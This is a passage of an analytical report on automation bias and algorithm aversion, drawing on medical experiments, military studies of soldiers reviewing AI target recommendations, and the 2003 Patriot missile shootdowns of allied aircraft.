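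This makes human review harder to rely on, because reviewers may check a better machine less carefully. It also adds to the problem of rare errors described earlier, because people who trust a consistently reliable aid may not look for errors at all.

Suppose 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those, so two wrong targets get through for every 100 nominations. If an upgrade halves the software's error rate, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of the errors, 2.5 get through, which is worse than before. If the upgrade had cut the error rate to 1 per cent, no more than one in 100 could get through, even if the reviewer caught nothing. A modest improvement is therefore more dangerous than a large one if it persuades people that the software no longer needs checking.

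The error rate can also rise after people have stopped checking. Software that has identified vehicles well in open desert may do badly in a city, and reviewers who learned to trust it in the desert may take a while to notice.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each case included one drug that would harm the patient. Without a warning system, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49 per cent of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8 per cent. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, the students missed the dangerous drug in 78 per cent of cases. They also withheld the safe drug in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent without a warning system.

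The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen, and the researchers had told them to check it because the alerts were occasionally wrong. The false alarm may explain part of the rise in missed dangers, since students who had already removed one drug may have thought they had finished searching.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that wrong advice also misled experienced radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

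| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues report no ratings made without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the study's figures don't translate directly to practice.

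A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which contained harmless features that the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experts can evidently resist false alarms in some tasks, but nine readers split across three levels of experience provide little evidence about which tasks those are.

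### The Swedish mammography trial

Results from real screening look much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase, as both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists in the AI group also had 44 per cent less screen reading to do.

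The trial and the experiment with wrong suggestions are compatible, because Dratsch and colleagues separated out the cases in which the advice was wrong, while the Swedish researchers counted results across all cases. The figures for inexperienced radiologists imply that they would rate about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly if 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong. If only 3 per cent were wrong and they deferred just as much, they would rate about 78 per cent correctly, and their deference would hardly affect the average.

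The AI in Sweden also did a different job. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that it sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The sorting let the clinics spend less of their radiologists' time on low-risk scans. An army that used software mainly to speed up approvals would not get this benefit.

Screening has other advantages over a laboratory test. A radiologist who is unsure can call the woman back for more images instead of deciding immediately. Further tests reveal false alarms, and many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so clinics can count both kinds of error, although counting the missed cancers takes years. The trial compared two whole ways of working, so it cannot show how much each of these features contributed or how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes.

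### Rejecting good advice

People also refuse advice that would have helped them. In the prescribing experiment, the students still prescribed the dangerous drug in 8 per cent of the cases where a correct alert had warned them. Some justified this by noting that the patient already took the drug regularly. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, lists both algorithm aversion and automation bias as risks when doctors work with AI.

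Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. They asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Reviewers of weapons decisions may likewise overreact to one conspicuous mistake. If software labels a school bus as a tank, they may reject correct target nominations for the next week, yet keep trusting the software after less obvious errors, such as an outdated address.

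*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content, such as writing, showed greater gains.

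Adding AI also improved results when people had outperformed the AI alone, but adding a person worsened them when the AI had been better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the advice. As software overtakes people at identifying vehicles, human reviewers may therefore make identifications less accurate unless they have information that the software lacks.

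It is unclear from the average whether people lost accuracy by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. The average also doesn't mean that AI made people less accurate than they would have been alone, because the benchmark was whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An officer using software could make fewer mistakes than an officer without it, but more than the software alone.

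The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups of doctors and AI models together were more accurate than either alone because they made different kinds of errors. The researchers pooled diagnoses that the doctors and the models had reached separately. A target reviewer, however, usually sees the software's answer first, which makes the reviewer more likely to make the same errors as the software.

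### Advice in fluent prose

A language model can give reasons for its advice, whereas the aids in the older experiments mostly gave an instruction or a label. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident, fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no clinical study that had tested this directly.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied on the model's answer more when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when sources were included. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

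If target reviewers reacted the same way, attaching a paragraph of reasons to each nomination would lower both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. A headquarters would see fewer refusals and might conclude that the explanations were working.

Doctors can also follow a model's wrong advice on cases they are competent to judge. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received correct advice on all six cases, and the other received deliberately wrong advice on three. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent. The drop was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the scores include the three cases on which the second group received correct advice.

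*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a subtler form of deference among trainee radiologists, who classified breast images and then decided on each patient's care after seeing a language model's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, their decisions about treatment and follow-up became significantly less accurate, but their classifications did not. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's care to fit the wrong estimate.

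A target reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by recognising market stalls in the video but approving the strike because the software rates the site as a serious threat. The reviewer would still get full marks on a test that covered only identifying what was in the picture.

### From the clinic to the target list

Students, pilots and doctors have all tended to check an automated aid less when it is usually reliable. Their tasks had little in common, so people who review targets are unlikely to be immune. High stakes and professional training do not seem to prevent this tendency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits to show that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

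The danger of a missing warning probably also applies to weapons decisions. The medical students were worse at spotting a dangerous drug when they had a faulty warning system than when they had none. Targeting software that usually warns of a nearby hospital could make people less likely to look for one when no warning appears.

The rates at which people deferred in these experiments do not carry over to weapons decisions, because researchers planted errors in anything from 12 per cent of cases to every case in a condition, and participants knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. An officer who fears killing civilians may check more carefully than a student, while one whose own troops are under fire may be less willing to reject the system's advice. Only tests with military participants and realistic targets can show which effect is stronger.

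The participants also had reliable information to check the advice against. The flight students had perfect gauges, and the medical students had a standard drug reference. A target reviewer may have blurred footage and an informant's week-old report, either of which could be wrong. This makes deferring to the software easier to justify, and a reviewer who does check may not find the error. The meta-analysis has a related limit because its experiments scored people on measurable performance. Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive has no agreed correct answer to score against, so the finding that people make good software less accurate is only weak evidence about this part of a reviewer's job.

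Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also learn what the software looks for and try to fool it by using decoys or hiding equipment in places it tends to rank low. The software's error rate could then jump after months of good performance, when reviewers have the least reason to suspect it.

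## Do soldiers and officers defer to AI advice about targets?

Legal scholars who write about targeting software often assume that its users will approve nearly everything it recommends. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight, and that the software may exclude people from decisions with legal consequences. Shereshevsky objects that writers often assert this "rubber stamp" view without evidence, and that it could become conventional wisdom through repetition alone. He notes that people are often reluctant to rely on a machine when the stakes are high, as they are in targeting.

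In experiments that simulated military decisions, a few hundred cadets and about 2,000 Israeli military personnel did not simply approve whatever a machine suggested. It is harder to say whether they would have caught its mistakes, because most of the experiments did not measure that.

### Friend or enemy?

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They relied on a few features, such as wing taper and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person tried to identify ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the adviser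 as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

The estimated rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Background was measured by an index of what people knew about AI, what they had heard about it and what AI they had used. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for the top of the scale is based on few people, though, as only 25 of the 9,000 got full marks on both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

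These figures count all changed answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so they do not by themselves show automation bias. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, about as many as by guessing, and so had little to lose by listening to an adviser. A further analysis, which separated good changes from bad ones, found that among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people choose when to listen to it, and not just make them listen less.

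### The West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results come from the easier rounds in which an AI gave the advice. Participants in these rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

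| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets' rate of 3.9 per cent covers all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the rates roughly doubled to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets were still less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice.

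The 8.3 per cent leaves out cases in which a cadet had already misidentified the aircraft and so agreed with the AI's wrong advice from the start. The researchers do not count these cases as automation bias, which is fair, since the AI did not cause the mistake. At an approval step, however, the wrong target would still get through, so the figure does not mean that cadets caught the other 91.7 per cent of errors.

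Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, which allows a rough estimate of the catch rate. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, about 23 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice would match a cadet's own mistake, and cadets would abandon a correct answer to follow another eight. That leaves a catch rate of about 69 per cent. The same calculation gives about 34 per cent for civilians. In both groups, more errors would get through because people misidentified aircraft than because they deferred to the AI.

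The figures for rejected advice need a larger correction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians. But they count a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers, which includes everyone who already had the right answer and so agreed with the AI.

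If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 "rejections" make up 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Most of them cannot have been refusals. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time at the outset, so about 200 of the 229 were probably agreements with the AI. In the 60 or so rounds where correct advice contradicted a cadet's answer, the cadet seems to have accepted it about half the time. On the same assumptions, civilians accepted it only about a fifth of the time. These estimates would shift if participants did better or worse than they had in practice, but they suggest that cadets also made better use of correct advice, a difference that the nearly identical published rates do not show.

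Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human adviser as for an AI, so their reluctance had little to do with the adviser being an AI. Rejecting the advice was also sensible, rather than a sign of algorithm aversion, because the advice was right only half the time. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time unaided would have done better to ignore all of it.

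Cadets did respond to how the adviser was described, switching nearly twice as often when told it had "undergone extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army with honest testing. In the experiment, however, the advisers described as tested were right no more often than the others. An officer who relies on such assurances therefore depends on the office that issues them to be accurate.

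The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at spotting aircraft is unlikely to explain all of it.

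### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

The experiments closest to a real approval step are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky. They built a replica of the interface and functions of an AI system that a military had used for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence about a target that came from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective.

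According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

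The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog (Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The finding is strong evidence that soldiers trusted the machine less than they trusted an officer, but it doesn't show whether they trusted either the right amount.

A soldier can be averse to algorithms compared with people and still rely on them too much. Suppose a soldier approves 90 per cent of an officer's nominations and 80 per cent of a machine's. Judged by approval rates, the soldier is averse to the machine. But if 40 per cent of the machine's nominations are wrong, at least a quarter of those the soldier approves will be wrong, even if every refusal was correct.

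Being less willing to approve targets makes soldiers a better filter against error only if the extra refusals are mainly of wrong nominations. Measuring willingness to approve cannot show whether they are.

The finding about collateral damage is more encouraging. A reviewer who is unsure of a target should demand better evidence when many civilians are nearby, because the strike is likely to harm them whether or not the target is real. But if soldiers apply this caution mostly to machines, they could more readily accept an officer's mistaken report in the strikes where a mistake would kill the most people.

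It is also unclear how often a commander in a working headquarters would know that a target nomination came from a machine, since an analyst may pass it on. If soldiers trust people more than machines, they could be more likely to believe a machine's error when it reaches them through an analyst.

The disappearance of the gap also has two possible explanations. More detail may have helped soldiers judge each target on its merits, as the abstract's phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests. Or it may have made the machine's nominations more convincing, so that soldiers approved more of them, both good and bad. Comparing approval rates by source cannot distinguish between these explanations.

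A reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier's blog wrote that men, conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, approval depends partly on who reviews the strike, whatever the software recommends.

### When people can see for themselves

Two simulations of decisions to kill gave nearly opposite results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), civilians played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemy fighters or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

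In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent after disagreement. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction had included a warning that it was fallible.

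Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot happened to agree with them, although its opinion contained no information. A commander who asks how sure the reviewer is could therefore get a more reassuring answer because an uninformative machine agreed.

Participants were less likely to change their minds if they had initially identified civilians than if they had initially identified enemies, so the robot had somewhat less influence when it pushed them towards firing. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

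The Australian experiment used military participants and found that the AI advice had almost no influence on them. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

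Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels entirely.

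The wrong labels did not measurably mislead the trainees, but the correct labels did not help them either, and they needed help. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the sharper footage, trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten when they saw a rifle, but wrongly shot the stranger about seven times in ten when they saw a camera.

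The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues split the decisions into four analyses. In one, the odds of a correct decision were about twice as high with correct labels as with incorrect ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In others, the odds were slightly lower with correct labels.

The two simulations may have produced different results because the Australian trainees could watch the stranger throughout the clip, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol to check the advice against. Those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had also been more confident in it than those who changed theirs. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the Australian experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit their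 conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own perception. Other differences between the studies could matter too. For example, one tested trainee officers and the other tested civilians.

If this explanation is right, reviewers will be most independent when the target is a rifle or a tank that they can see in the video. When they have to judge what a building is used for or whether a man belongs to an armed group, they are closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. The Israeli soldiers don't fit this explanation neatly, because they tended to favour an officer's report over a machine's when they had little detail. But Holbrook's participants were comparing a robot's answer with their own uncertain memory, not with another person's report.

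### Advice about how many civilians to sacrifice

Advice may also change how people weigh civilians' lives against soldiers' lives. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant, either a humanoid robot or a person. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about six million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with about four million.

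The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their answers (48.8 per cent of those with the robot and 47.6 per cent of those with the human). The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answers.

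The robot was about as persuasive as the person, which fits neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. However, there was no comparison group of cadets who answered twice without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. The order of recommendations seems to matter as much as their source. A reviewer who hears only the first recommendation, as is likely at an approval step, would keep the view they held after hearing it.

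*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and was subject to human control and international oversight. Lushenko considers this evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes, and the attitudes of the pilots in the simulated engine fire did not match their behavior.

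### Before or after the recommendation

The West Point cadets and the participants in the experiments with robots gave their own answers before they saw any advice. Reviewers in an approval step usually don't, because they first learn of the target from the nomination. In the scene that opens Talbert's article, the software highlights a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and the commander has no earlier answer to compare with it.

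Answering first probably makes the West Point results look better than those of an approval step would. A cadet who has just called an aircraft friendly notices when the AI calls it hostile, and has a reason to look again. A reviewer who sees "hostile" first may look for signs in the picture that confirm it. The radiologists described in the last section, who saw the AI's suggestion while rating each mammogram, did much worse with wrong suggestions than the cadets did. Their task was different, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the order. Holbrook's results also show that answering first does not protect people who are unsure of their answer.

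The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than an army would accept from software in use, with the aircraft advice wrong about half the time. Ten or 12 rounds are too few for people to get into the habit of trusting a reliable system, and people in other fields checked least once they had that habit. Tossell's cadets spent three months with their assistant, but the experiment then gave them a moral dilemma and didn't test whether they noticed the assistant's factual mistakes.

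The West Point test also did not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It could not show what cadets would do if the AI failed to warn them of a friendly aircraft.

None of the experiments reproduced the fatigue, the queue of targets or the pressure from commanders to strike quickly that reviewers would face in a wartime headquarters. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey and received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks for doing so. Participants also knew that researchers would examine their answers, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift. On the other hand, real stakes could make reviewers more cautious than volunteers in an experiment.

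### Rubber stamps and reluctant soldiers

Studies give little support to the claim that soldiers naturally do what a machine recommends. Israeli personnel preferred an officer's advice to a machine's, West Point cadets mostly kept their own answers, and the Australian trainees apparently paid little attention to the labels. The highest rates of deference in a simulated decision to kill came from civilians who could not remember what they had seen. The evidence is too weak to treat automation bias as a settled fact about military reviewers, as some scholars do.

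But the rubber-stamp argument does not depend only on psychology. Dorsey and Bo are also concerned with system errors and speed, and a reviewer with 20 seconds and no second source may approve a wrong target without trusting the software at all. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting mistakes, not the operator's automation bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Experiments on individuals who are free to refuse the advice cannot show what happens when refusing is difficult.

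An army would be equally mistaken to treat algorithm aversion as a safeguard. Soldiers who distrust a system may reject its correct warnings too. Their distrust may also fade as the system proves reliable, or disappear when the screen shows more detail. That kind of change in the display affected the Israeli participants' preference for human officers.

The Australian study came closest to measuring a military reviewer's catch rate and false refusal rate, because the labels appeared with the footage and each clip had a correct decision. However, its labels only identified objects and did not recommend an attack. In a closer test, trained reviewers would receive each nomination before they had formed a view. The researchers would know which nominations were wrong and would count correct and mistaken refusals over a full shift.

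## What did human judgment do in the Patriot shootdowns and the 1983 false missile alarm?

People involved in wartime accidents face real danger and make decisions that can kill, though these cases lack the controls of an experiment. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. In both cases the software had classified a friendly aircraft, or a false radar track near one, as an enemy missile.

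A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a van and several missile launchers. A single switch sets whether the operator is in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode).

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to control each step of an engagement.

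### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The system sent the detected object an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The system received no answer, and the crew launched a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

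The British summary states that the crew launched the missile, so a person apparently approved the attack, but the summary does not name the firing mode. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which means only that the battery had no direct links to its battalion headquarters. Hawley connects both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, which leaves some doubt about what the operator did.

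The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first warning and the time left once the system was ready to fire.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Delay alone might have saved the aircraft, even if no one in the crew had suspected a mistake. But a real anti-radiation missile could kill a crew that waited for a clearer identification.

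The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The IFF check gave the Patriot crew little protection, because the software had already used the missing reply as one of its reasons for classifying the track as hostile. This was a common-cause failure, since the same fault affected both the software's classification and the crew's check.

The crew lacked other information that might have helped them identify the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with this picture, a crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft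 used, though this mode might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole device.

Knowledge of the specific threat from Iraq could have helped too. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also concentrated on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm.

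US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence. The British inquiry also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot.

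### The Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before the system fired. Some units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly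 confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Both batteries used Patriot equipment, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it must have seemed to people who thought they had two independent reports. In the last part of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's jet instead.

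Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the attack. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director in charge there said only "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning it as preparation. The director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news story from 2004, fits Hawley's version better. It reports that the centre ordered the battery to launch status and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so.

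If Hawley is right, a person released the weapon without deciding to attack. An inspector could have correctly confirmed that no launcher would fire without a human order, but nobody gave the order as a judgment about the target. The accident also supports Perrow's suspicion of added safeguards. The standby procedure was introduced in response to the first shootdown, and it meant that a routine order could also release the weapon, depending on how somebody else had set a switch.

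An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. White's father said that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, so anyone who realised the mistake would have had to act within that time. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

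### Crews who learned to trust the system

The Army taught its Patriot crews to rely on the software. The British inquiry found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust the software and that the way they operated the system was "largely automatic". Hawley describes an organisational culture of trusting the system "without question".

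Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but Hawley found that this information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Many users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

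Hawley finds automation bias in the operators but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. The shootdowns are therefore much better evidence for Kahn and colleagues' point that over-reliance can start with the organisation than for the idea that soldiers naturally defer to machines.

The training prepared crews for a heavy missile attack, in which they would have to trust the software. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

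Iraq's missile attacks were light, however, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. Patriot shot down only about one sortie in 20,000, yet two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, but real missiles were so few that a substantial share of its warnings were still false, and a crew would have been wrong to accept every one.

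Crews also had few ways to check a warning. The board found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The links for sharing radar tracks between Patriot, warning aircraft and Navy ships were "simply not there", so a battery could be "very much alone".

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first responded to the second shootdown by forbidding them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley argues that it effectively removed Patriot from the defence, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

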